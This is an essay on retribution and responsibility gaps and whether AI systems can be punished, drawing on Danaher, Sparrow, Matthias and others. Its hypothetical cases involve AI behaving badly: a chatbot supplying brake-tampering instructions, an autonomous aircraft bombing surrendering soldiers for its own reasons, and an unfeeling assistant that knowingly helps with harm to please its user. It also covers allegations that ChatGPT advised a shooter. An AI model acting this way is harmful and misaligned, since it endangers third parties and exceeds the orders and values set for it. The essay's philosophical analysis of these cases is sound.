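# Retribution gaps and whether AI systems can be punished for complying with harmful requests

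## What punishment is, and how a retribution gap arises

A retribution gap exists when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. The legal scholar John Danaher introduced the term in 2016 for harms that robots cause. It belongs to a longer debate in philosophy and law about who is responsible for the actions of machines that their makers do not fully control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that machines cannot be held responsible because they cannot be punished. Both were writing about fairly independent machines, whereas much of the harm that chatbots and similar AI systems contribute to begins with a person's request.

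Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to tamper with the brakes of his neighbour's car. The chatbot gives him instructions, he follows them, and the neighbour loses a leg in the crash. The case for punishing the man is simple, because he wanted the harm and acted to cause it. But the neighbour may feel that the man is not the only one to blame. If a friend had given the man the same instructions, knowing what they were for, the friend would probably stand trial too. Here the instructions came from a chatbot that a company built and sold, so it is less clear whom else a court could punish.

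Prosecutors in Florida have faced a similar question. According to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. His office had read the chatbot's conversations with a student whom the state accuses of killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University. Uthmeier says ChatGPT advised the student on what type of gun to use and whether it would work at short range. He also says his prosecutors told him they would charge a person with murder for giving those answers. The student has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage anything harmful.

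In September Uthmeier announced that he would push for laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). This suggests some doubt about how far existing law reaches. Later that month, in a case the state had brought against OpenAI on 1 June, he asked for a halt to development at the company (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026).

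### Three senses of responsibility

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating three senses of responsibility. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if its actions brought the outcome about. It is morally responsible if it is also a proper object of blame, which depends on whether it had the right mental capacities and used them at the time. (Danaher treats legal responsibility together with moral responsibility.) It is liable if it must then bear punishment or some other sanction. In his example, a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves blame for it, pays compensation and goes to jail. All three senses apply to the driver, so there is no need to distinguish them in this case.

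In the case of the brakes, the chatbot's instructions were among the causes of the crash, but the chatbot is a proper object of blame only if it was culpable. For Danaher, this means that it intended the harm, or was recklessly indifferent or grossly negligent about it. Many philosophers doubt that a program has the beliefs and intentions this requires.

Liability itself takes two forms, compensating the victim and being punished. A court might make the company compensate the neighbour without finding anyone culpable, since strict liability rules make a party pay whether or not it was at fault. Danaher thinks that such rules, or a public insurance fund, could fill most gaps in compensation. Gaps in punishment are harder to fill. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, and in proportion to what they deserve. On this view the penalty depends on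 culpability, and an insurance fund isn't culpable for the harm.

### Six conditions

Hart, drawing on the philosopher Antony Flew, gave what Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, calls arguably the classical definition of punishment. It has five elements. The philosopher Joel Feinberg supplied a sixth in an article of 1965. In plain words:

1. **Hard treatment.** Punishment involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
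2. **Offence.** It responds to a breach of legal rules.
3. **Offender.** It falls on the one who committed the offence, or who supposedly did.
4. **Deliberate imposition.** People other than the offender impose it intentionally.
5. **Authority.** Those who impose it act for the legal system whose rules the offender broke.
6. **Condemnation.** It expresses disapproval of the offender for the offence.

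Hart offered his five elements only as a definition of "the standard or central case" of punishment, and philosophers dispute every one of them. Several of these disputes bear directly on whether machines can be punished.

The hard treatment condition is difficult to apply to prisoners who get used to prison and stop minding it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, one reply is that such a prisoner is still punished, because most people would find prison a burden; another is that he is not. The first reply relies on a large population of human beings whose dislikes are well known. AI systems have no such population, so "normally considered unpleasant" has no settled meaning for a chatbot. Thomsen would also count a genuinely harmful consequence that is not unpleasant, so an offender without feelings might still be punished, provided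 that something can be bad for it.

A punishment must be intended to burden the offender. Taxes are a burden, but the state would be glad to raise the money without burdening anyone, whereas a punishment that burdened nobody would have failed. So a measure that merely happens to burden the offender does not meet condition 4. Hart also requires, more oddly, that the punishers be human. Thomsen points out that this would rule out punishment by the intelligent aliens of *Star Trek*, and sees no reason to keep the requirement.

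Feinberg's condition separates punishment from what he called nonpunitive penalties, such as parking tickets, demotions and failing grades. These are sanctions, meaning measures imposed for breaking a rule, but they carry no public condemnation. Sanction and condemnation usually occur together, as they do for a prisoner when "the very walls of his cell condemn him", a phrase quoted in *Punishment as Language*. But a judge can also denounce an offender without imposing a sanction.

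Hart warned against settling questions about punishment by definition, which he called a "definitional stop." His example was punishing the innocent. If "punishment" applies only to the guilty, then by definition nobody punishes the innocent, but the state can still lock them up, and someone still has to ask whether that is permissible. The same problem affects the argument that nobody can punish a machine because punishment is only for the culpable and machines are not culpable. A machine that fails one of the six conditions may still undergo something close to punishment, and people may have good or bad reasons for imposing it.

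### Five purposes

These conditions don't settle why anyone should punish. Theorists have offered five main purposes for punishment, and some depend more than others on the punished party feeling something.

Punishment justified by desert requires more of the offender than punishment justified on other grounds. If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, the offender must be culpable. It must also be able to suffer, or at least have interests that the punishment can set back, because a penalty that makes no difference to the offender cannot give it what it deserves.

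Deterrence works by threat. Specific deterrence is aimed at the offender, who should dislike the punishment enough to avoid another, or at least change its conduct to escape one. General deterrence is aimed at everyone else, and it can work even if the punished party feels nothing, so long as the onlookers would mind the same treatment. Studies summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy indicate that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the harshness of the sentence.

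Incapacitation prevents further offences by removing the means to commit them, so it does not depend on the offender feeling anything. A locked cell restrains a contented prisoner as well as a miserable one. But incapacitation can fail when others replace the offender. Imprisoning drug dealers does not appear to reduce drug crime, because others quickly take their places. Similarly, a user refused by one chatbot can try another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), some theorists deny that incapacitation is a punitive aim.

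Reform, like specific deterrence, aims at better conduct from the offender, but it works through moral motives instead of fear. How much the offender must be able to feel depends on what counts as success. For the philosopher Antony Duff, hard treatment should focus the offender's attention on the crime and help bring about repentance, which is impossible for anything that cannot feel regret. If better conduct is enough, engineers can often get it from a machine without any hardship. Researchers call some of these methods "punishment". In the studies that *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews, the word means conditioning, in which a program loses points or a robot loses power after a wrong move. Sending a training signal of this kind does not require condemning anyone.

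Finally, condemnation is a purpose of punishment as well as a condition of it, and whether punishment can achieve this purpose depends on who the message is for. Some theorists think it is for the offender, who must then be able to understand it, though not necessarily to feel pain. Others think it is for the community, including the victim. On their view, a court could denounce an offender that understood nothing, because the neighbour in the wheelchair would still hear the message.

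### How a gap arises

The usual starting point is Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Matthias argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual, whether written or implied, transfers control from the maker to the user. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because nobody expects candles to explode.

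Learning machines disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a self-steering vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, estimates how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not send it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on records it gathered only after landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so the maker cannot remove them all in advance. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic,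 or accept a responsibility gap, where neither maker nor user can fairly be blamed for some harms.

Matthias's argument is stronger for a particular accident than for the decision to sell the machine, since he concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for marketing it without a proper warning of the dangers. Few people want to punish anyone over a lost vehicle on Mars. For accidents without fault, Matthias points to taxation and insurance, which spread the cost. Danaher's retribution gap concerns the wish of people who have been harmed to see a culpable person punished, which money does not satisfy.

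Compliance, meaning that an AI system does what a user or operator asked, changes the situation Matthias described. No one asked the vehicle to drive into the hole, but someone did ask how to tamper with the brakes, and he is culpable by any standard. Danaher accepts that where a machine is little more than a tool, the blame goes to the human who controls it, and that one agent can deserve blame for what another does under its control or influence. The requester is therefore a fit target for the neighbour's retribution, and any gap covers only the share of blame that a human helper would have carried. The gap is larger if the requester meant no harm and could not have expected any, or if the system went well beyond the request.

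The size of the retribution gap depends partly on the chatbot's makers. A company cannot predict each answer that its chatbot will give, but it can predict that some users will ask for help with crimes. The Florida subpoenas, which demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm, seek evidence of what the company knew and did about this. Evidence of recklessness would narrow the gap, since someone at the company would be culpable as well as the user. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, which a wrench cannot do, so it is easy to see a harmful answer as a failure to refuse. Whether that makes the chatbot an accomplice or only a faulty product depends on the capacities that culpability requires.

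### Weights, instances and retraining

The AI model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs by multiplying signals by a vast quantity of stored numbers called weights. During training, developers run examples through the network and adjust the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the desired ones. As Matthias stressed, the trained network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to find out by testing it. Anyone who has the weights can run copies of the model, called instances, and a popular chatbot has a great many running at once. Retraining adjusts the weights again, which changes the behaviour of every instance that uses the new version. Restriction leaves the weights unchanged and limits what the model may do or who may use it, for example with a filter that blocks certain requests. Deprecation, or retirement,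 withdraws the model from use, and the developer may keep or delete the weights.

This makes it hard to say who the offender in condition 3 would be. Ungless and colleagues ask what "the accused" is when an AI system runs in many places or exists in several versions. The instance that told the man about the brakes may have stopped running minutes later, long before the crash. The weights that produced its answer still exist, but withdrawing them would also take the model away from other users, most of whom ask for nothing criminal. If the developer retrains the model instead, later instances use weights that did not produce the answer, while the old version may remain unchanged in storage.

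## Sparrow's case: a robot aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a crime that no human asked for, unlike the brakes case, where the man who asked the chatbot wanted the harm that followed. A pilotless aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The soldiers pose no immediate threat to anyone.

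Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft did not mistake its target and that its orders were clear. It knew the situation and the likely consequences, and it had reasons for attacking. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may have meant to frighten other enemy troops, test its weapons, or avenge robots that the enemy had recently destroyed. None of these reasons justifies the bombing, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried for it.

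Sparrow imagines an aircraft that has knowledge and reasons, granting for the sake of argument much of what Danaher's account of culpability requires. He can then ask whether a machine that knew what it was doing could be responsible for it.

No army had such an aircraft in 2007, although armies already called some weapons autonomous. The US Air Force was developing a munition that would search 33 square miles for targets and choose among three warhead settings. Sparrow thinks that weapons of this kind raise no moral questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument concerns machines that act on their own beliefs and desires, revise them and learn from experience, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. The US Department of Defense uses a broader definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further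 intervention by an operator, whether or not it has goals of its own. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), weapons that meet this definition are now in the field, and in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected a system that detects drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

### Why someone must answer for each death

Sparrow relies on just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how states may fight wars. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone is morally and legally responsible for enemy deaths, especially those of civilians. It is not enough that someone caused them.

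He bases this requirement on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, their killers treat them like vermin. The soldiers' relatives are also entitled to know who is responsible and why the soldiers were killed. The rules of war also apply only if someone can be held responsible. For example, the rule that armies must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets assumes that people can identify who made an attack. If they couldn't, courts could not prosecute war crimes, and Sparrow expects that armies would then fight with less restraint.

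The requirement allows for accidental deaths in war for which nobody is to blame, which Sparrow regards as regrettable but inevitable. But he rules out weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides which people they kill.

Armies could avoid the problem by requiring a human to approve every attack, and Sparrow accepts that this would work for a while. When he wrote to the manager of a US Army programme for unmanned fighting vehicles, the manager was quick to say that humans would do so. But Sparrow expects the practice to erode. Air combat may become too fast for people to make the decisions, and an enemy can jam or destroy the communication link. Once one country fields weapons that need no approval, others have a strong incentive to follow. A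 person may also rely on a machine's earlier decision, as when a fighter pilot fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile.

US policy still requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The appropriate level may depend on how fast the fighting is.

### The programmer and the commanding officer

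The programmers are obvious candidates for blame, because the aircraft was presumably not supposed to bomb surrendering soldiers. Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame them only if they were negligent, and they might not have been. If they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

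Sparrow's example weakens this reply. In a note, he explains that the aircraft's reasons are those an observer would attribute to it to make sense of its behaviour. Inside the machine there might only be a calculation that weighs objectives such as damaging enemy morale, preserving friendly forces and gathering data on new bombs. But people would have chosen these objectives. If they told a weapon to damage morale without making prisoners off limits, the bombing looks like the result of their negligence. Sparrow's argument works better for a machine whose values have moved far from the ones its makers gave it.

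Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and an officer who orders their use accepts that risk. Sparrow accepts this comparison if "autonomous" only means "unpredictable". But armies buy smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do, and the aircraft differs from a shell in that it chooses its targets. If it really chooses, its orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and the officer could be punished for a decision she did not control. This risk grows as the machine becomes more autonomous, until at some point it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible.

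Both replies assume that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. Sparrow admits that this oversimplifies, since other people can share responsibility by helping or creating the circumstances, and whether one party's responsibility excludes another's is open to dispute. He still holds that an autonomous agent's actions are its own, which prevents others from being responsible for them in the same way.

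### The machine

That leaves the aircraft itself. Sparrow's argument that it cannot be responsible has four premises:

1. To hold someone morally responsible for a wrong is to regard them as a fit object of blame, and therefore of punishment.
2. It must therefore be possible at least to imagine punishing them.
3. Treatment counts as punishment only if the one who undergoes it suffers, and the suffering must move us as human suffering does.
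4. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer in this way.

It follows that, for the foreseeable future, no machine can be morally responsible for what it does.

The second premise allows for criminals who escape punishment. A murderer who dies before his trial is still guilty, because it would have been appropriate to punish him. Sparrow argues that it makes no sense to call something guilty if people cannot imagine punishing it for what it did. The obstacle to punishing the aircraft is the kind of thing it is.

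Sparrow imagines how a machine might be punished if it were as intelligent as a person and had goals beyond its military duties. If it earned wages to spend on its own projects, the authorities could dock them for minor offences. For serious crimes they could confine it, physically or by restricting its program. They could damage it, or send electric shocks through the electrodes that detect damage in combat. For war crimes they could destroy it. Sparrow thinks these measures might satisfy "our psychological need for revenge", but that they would be punishment only if they made the machine suffer.

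Sparrow supports this by appealing to the purposes of punishment. Retributivism seems to require that offenders suffer, and he thinks deterrence suggests the same, although this is less clear for general deterrence. Whether reform requires suffering depends on what motives it must produce. Some philosophers reject the third premise and argue that a wrongdoer who cannot suffer may still deserve punishment.

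The suffering must also be of the right kind. If the widow of one of the soldiers asked whether the aircraft had been punished enough, it would not satisfy her to hear that its gears were short of oil or that it could no longer play chess online. People would have to be able to feel sympathy for the machine, or remorse if its suffering turned out to be unnecessary. If investigators later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the first machine and owed it compensation.

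Sparrow's test depends partly on how people react. He requires machines to have inner states as complex as ours and to express them in ways that establish "the moral reality of these states". A machine that suffered but gave no sign of it would fail, although it might be just as badly off as one that could cry out.

### A machine that could suffer

Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard, but his argument does not depend on that belief. If one did, he argues, people would instinctively go to its aid, care about its welfare and grieve when it was destroyed. They could then hold it responsible for bombing the prisoners, but they would also be responsible for how they treated it, because it would be a full moral person.

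Making the aircraft a moral person that could be punished would defeat the purpose of building it. Armies want robots so that they can fight without putting their own soldiers at risk. If the aircraft were a moral person, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it in a soldier's place would spare nobody. An army therefore should not treat a machine as expendable if the machine can be punished.

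Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, presents a similar dilemma but rejects humanlike machines for a different reason. He thinks it would be cruel to create beings with capacities like ours just to send them out to kill and be killed. This objection covers cases that Sparrow's does not. An army might want humanlike machines because they react faster than pilots, and it would keep this advantage even if the machines were moral persons. Zárdai would still object to creating them.

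### Child soldiers and the region between tool and agent

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. Children make their own decisions and are far more autonomous than any robot that existed when he wrote. But they do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do, so they cannot understand the connection between a punishment and their crime, and are not fit objects of punishment. The adults who order them into battle do not control them, so in Sparrow's view it is hard to assign responsibility for the killings.

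He uses the comparison to describe a range of cases. Things with little or no autonomy are at the bottom and can only be causes. If anyone is responsible for the harm they do, it is the person who put them in a position to do it. Full moral agents are at the top. They are responsible for their own actions and can make moral claims on others. The region between has fuzzy boundaries. Entities there have goals of their own, so their actions do not simply belong to whoever set them in motion, but they are not developed enough to be fully responsible. Sparrow says people usually ignore this region and treat everything as either a tool or a full agent. He can easily imagine machines entering it from below but finds it hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

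Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a death, but deny that this excuses commanders. Their example of such a gap is the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully morally responsible for it.

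The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, has abducted children in central and eastern Africa and forced them to fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who took part are responsible for the killings these children commit. They think the same principle applies when the task is permissible. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. Likewise, those who send a nearly autonomous aircraft into battle are responsible for its unjust killings.

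This is a good reply where the commander had reason to expect the harm, as Kony did. Its implications for a machine with a good record are less clear. Sparrow points out that child soldiers need not be unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the intended person than a bomb dropped from a great height. If the aircraft had passed every test and flown thousands of missions without a crime, an officer who used it might not be negligent. Even if she was slightly careless, her fault would be small compared with the massacre of prisoners.

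### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that a responsible agent must be able to suffer punishment, and that it is unfair to pick an officer to blame after the event. But they think a person of high rank, such as a general or a president, could accept the blame beforehand by signing a "blank check" to take punishment for whatever the machines did, including things nobody could have predicted. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the machines.

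Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a general accept blame in advance extends an existing practice. A ship's captain takes the blame for what her officers do, even when nobody can trace their conduct back to her, because she accepted this when she took the post. The proposal also gives the general a strong incentive to check how the machines behave. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that it resembles scapegoating, since people would create the connection between the general and the bombing rather than discover it, but they argue that informed consent makes the arrangement fair.

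Consent largely answers Sparrow's worry about injustice to the officer, but it may not give the soldiers' families what they want. In Hart's terms, a signature can make someone liable without making them a proper object of blame. A guarantor, for example, must repay a loan if the borrower defaults, but we don't think the guarantor behaved badly. A general who took every precaution before signing does not deserve a war criminal's sentence, so a retributivist would have trouble justifying one. If she signed recklessly, she is culpable for her recklessness, and would have been even without the signature. Champagne and Tonkens concede that victims may not always be satisfied, but think some fair retribution is better than none.

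### Whether the gap decides the matter

Simpson and Müller also question whether the responsibility requirement should settle which weapons are permissible. They start with bridges, which engineers do not build to survive every possible event because that would cost too much. Society decides how reliable bridges must be, and Simpson and Müller call this the tolerance level. If a bridge collapses under conditions that it should have survived, an engineer, inspector or user is responsible. But if it collapses in the worst rain for 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

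Some products can't be judged by a single failure. Suppose the tolerance level for a malaria drug is hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets that level, because that depends on how many other patients have them. Simpson and Müller treat robots in the same way. An army might be allowed to use robots that attack no more than one civilian for every 100 combatants, say, and nobody would be to blame for civilian deaths within that limit.

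The obvious objection is that robots would move the danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller reply with an example about how to share out risk, which they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a one in 500,000 chance of death, and a government can choose among several policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
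|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Reduction for most, increase for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second but puts some people in greater danger for the sake of others, and many people would find that wrong. The fourth reduces everyone's risk, though by unequal amounts. Simpson and Müller think robots could be like the fourth policy. An army that used them would remove the risk to its own soldiers, and enemy civilians would also be safer than if human soldiers were fighting. In their view, this is acceptable as long as the robots pose less risk to civilians than a human army would and that risk is as low as technology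 allows.

Much depends on the comparison with a human army. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) criticises the related argument that some civilians would prefer robots to badly behaved troops. He says an invader who offers this choice is coercing them, because the invader is the source of both dangers. Simpson and Müller ask what civilians could reasonably agree to, rather than relying on actual consent, but civilians could reasonably object to both a robot army and a human one.

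Even if using the aircraft was permissible, the bombing could leave a retribution gap. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some killings, but deny that this is a sufficient reason to ban the weapon.

By 2016, when he wrote in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Sparrow had begun to rely on a different objection. He accepted that autonomous weapons might be able to distinguish military from civilian targets in some settings, such as anti-submarine warfare, but argued that leaving the decision to a machine fails to respect the humanity of the people it kills. He concedes that if the robot is only a tool, whether using it is disrespectful depends partly on what people take its use to express. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in this way. Simpson and Müller expect the sense of disrespect to fade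 as robots become familiar. Sparrow wrote in his 2016 article that it could also harden, and pointed out that public outrage had helped to establish the prohibition on poison gas.

Simpson and Müller propose regulation instead of a ban, and they think governments that fail to regulate would share the blame for killings that proper standards would have prevented. International agreement is limited so far. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A country that refuses to sign can still regulate its own weapons.

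### Which premises apply to chatbots

Military and civilian systems now overlap. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) refers to reports that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, in the war with Iran. But some of Sparrow's premises apply only to war. Civilian life has no rule that someone must be responsible for every death, and people accept that some fatal accidents are nobody's fault. The aim of sparing soldiers also has no direct equivalent in civilian life. But companies value being able to copy a chatbot, run it all day and delete it without considering its interests. If a chatbot could suffer in the way Sparrow requires for punishment, they would lose much of that freedom.

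The four premises about the machine do not mention war, so they apply to chatbots unchanged. Sparrow's remarks about programmers also apply, including his point that a warning can shift responsibility to the user. It is harder to find a counterpart to the commanding officer. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023) extends Champagne and Tonkens's proposal to all robots, so that the person who activates a robot could accept responsibility for what it does. This suits a business that sets a software agent to work unsupervised much better than it suits someone who opens a chatbot to find a recipe. In the recipe case, the company that built the chatbot may be a better candidate to accept responsibility.

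Most chatbots that comply with harmful requests fall lower on Sparrow's range of autonomy than his aircraft. He contrasts autonomous agents with those that act on the ends of others, and a chatbot that explains to a man how to tamper with brakes is serving the man's ends. A software agent that is given a goal and chooses a harmful way to reach it, which nobody requested, is closer to the aircraft. Even an ordinary chatbot can refuse, so the man's request alone does not determine its answer. A tolerance level would be useful here. A regulator could test a chatbot on many harmful requests and limit how often it may comply, much as it would for a drug's side effects.

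None of this would punish the chatbot. Champagne and Tonkens respond to a proposal to reprogram robots after an atrocity by saying that this may prevent the next crime but leaves the first one unpunished. The same is true of retraining a chatbot. Sparrow's test of the innocent machine also suggests that retraining isn't punishment. Suppose a developer retrains its chatbot because of the brake instructions, then learns that the man got them from a competitor's product. The developer might regret the expense, but few people would think it owed the chatbot compensation.

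## The wrongdoer who cannot suffer: is guilt possible without punishment?

Sparrow's argument about the aircraft also implies that a chatbot that cannot suffer is not guilty, however well it understands the crime it is helping with. We can test the argument by imagining an accomplice that has everything culpability seems to require except feelings.

Suppose that the man who wants to tamper with his neighbour's brakes consults a machine. The machine understands what the instructions are for and what a crash could do to the neighbour. It knows that helping would be wrong, can explain why, and has refused similar requests for that reason. It could refuse this one too, but it helps because it gives more weight to satisfying its users than to the neighbour's safety. Yet it feels nothing, neither pleasure nor pain, and if it apologises after the crash, it does so without any feeling of regret.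 We can ask what such a machine would deserve even if none exists.

The word "guilt" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A person is guilty of a crime if they are culpable for it, whatever they feel, and they feel guilt if it pains them to think of what they did. The unfeeling machine in this example never feels guilt, but it might still be culpable.

A limit on how often such machines may comply with harmful requests, like the tolerance levels that Simpson and Müller propose, would not settle whether a machine that complied deserved blame. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, imagines a battalion of human soldiers whose training makes them as safe for civilians as current methods allow. If one of them commits a war crime, we cannot tell from the battalion's good record whether she deserves blame, because she chose to commit it. Cogley thinks the same would be true of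 a machine that really made choices.

### Guilty people who escape punishment

Human wrongdoers often escape punishment without being any less guilty. Sparrow accepts that a murderer who dies before his trial is still guilty. Florida State University philosopher Randolph Clarke argues that someone who is blameworthy for an action always remains so, according to a university article on his paper *Still Guilty*. Cogley uses a similar idea against the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, who defends autonomous weapons. Kershnar points out that a person about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend others, even though nobody will be able to hold her accountable for her mistakes. He infers that autonomous weapons do not need an accountable user either. Cogley replies that the dying woman can still deserve blame after her death, whereas the complaint about robots is that nobody deserves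 blame.

A diplomat who kills a pedestrian while driving drunk may be immune from prosecution in the country where it happened, but the pedestrian's family would still be right to call the diplomat guilty. Zając's *Punishing Robots* mentions the immunity that the Allies granted to Emperor Hirohito of Japan after the Second World War. That immunity did not change whatever guilt he had.

The prisoner who does not mind prison is a different case, because the state treats him as it treats other prisoners and only his reaction differs. His sentence is still punishment on Hart's definition, because people normally dislike prison. Deleting the unfeeling helper does not meet that definition, because there is no group of similar machines that mind deletion.

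A defender of Sparrow can reply that only circumstances prevent us from punishing the murderer, the diplomat or the prisoner, so we can easily imagine punishing them. On this view, the helper can't be punished because of the kind of thing it is.

This reply depends on what has to stay the same when we imagine punishing someone. The helper passes the test easily if we may imagine its developer giving it the capacity to suffer. If it must stay as it is, it fails, but so would a human being born unable to suffer. Suppose such a man poisons his business partner for the insurance money. He plans the murder for months and knows that it is wrong. Most people would call him guilty, and it would be odd to say that he is guilty only because other human beings can suffer. Sparrow could answer that people would respond to the poisoner as a fellow human being, but then his guilt would depend more on their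 reactions than on what he did. Anyone who wants to acquit the helper must also acquit the poisoner or find some other difference between them.

### Deserving to feel guilty

One influential theory of blame gives a reason to acquit them both. Many philosophers follow P. F. Strawson in explaining blame through the resentment of victims, the indignation of onlookers, and the guilt of wrongdoers who blame themselves. On this approach, a person is blameworthy if it is appropriate to respond to them with these emotions, but philosophers disagree about what makes the response appropriate.

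Peter Graham and Pamela Hieronymi compare blame to other judgements that can be correct or mistaken. Graham's example is fear, which is appropriate towards a tiger, because tigers are dangerous, but not towards a kitten. Likewise, resentment is appropriate if the wrongdoer showed ill will or a lack of respect. Blame then happens in the person who blames, and the wrongdoer need not suffer or even know about it. On this view, the neighbour could appropriately resent the unfeeling helper if its disregard for his safety counts as disrespect.

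Carlsson, in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, objects that a theory of blameworthiness should also explain why we may express blame, since scolding and reproach can hurt. He uses the case of Phineas Gage, whose character changed for the worse after an iron rod went through his brain. If Gage then made a cruel joke at a woman's expense, she could truthfully say that he had shown ill will. But he might fairly object if she berated him, because the accident had made him like that. So a person's ill will is not enough to justify treating them harshly.

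What blameworthy people deserve must be something that happens in their own minds, rather than other people's expressions of resentment. Carlsson asks us to imagine John and Paul, who have committed equally serious crimes without excuse. John cares what others think, so a scolding leaves him miserable, while Paul shrugs it off. Carlsson thinks they have not both got what they deserve, even though they were treated the same. A bully may even be proud that his victim protests, because it impresses his friends.

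Carlsson concludes that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilt. He holds that guilt necessarily involves suffering ("if it doesn't hurt, it isn't guilt"), so equally blameworthy people deserve equal guilt and therefore equal suffering. But the suffering must come from recognising what they did. A criminal who is upset only about his reputation has not had what he deserves. Carlsson uses this theory to explain why we don't blame people for what they could not control, since nobody deserves to suffer for such things.

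Clarke also connects blame with deserved guilt, but he thinks people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy, whereas Carlsson explains blameworthiness in terms of deserved guilt. In *Reason to Feel Guilty*, Clarke and Rawling argue that whatever makes someone blameworthy, such as having freely and knowingly done wrong, is also a reason for her to feel guilty, and that having this reason is enough for her to deserve to feel guilty. *Moral Responsibility as Guiltworthiness* defends a view close to Carlsson's, on which people are responsible for a wrong, in the sense of being liable for it, if and only if they deserve to feel guilty about it.

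To conclude that the unfeeling helper cannot be blameworthy, we must also assume that nobody can deserve a feeling they are incapable of having. Carlsson does not discuss an agent that can feel nothing. His example of Paul, who seldom feels guilt but deserves to feel as much of it as John does, shows only that people can deserve guilt they don't feel. People can deserve things they will never get, as a nurse may deserve a medal that no government awards.

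There is some reason to accept the premise, though. Carlsson holds that if someone deserves to feel guilty, it would be good in itself for them to feel it, and others have some reason to bring this about. Nobody can have a reason to make the helper feel guilty if that is impossible. Similarly, a reason to feel guilty seems pointless when it applies to something that cannot feel. Philosophers who accept the premise can acquit the helper, but they also have to acquit the poisoner. Carlsson already exempts people who cannot recognise moral reasons, but the poisoner recognises and ignores them, so acquitting him is harder to accept.

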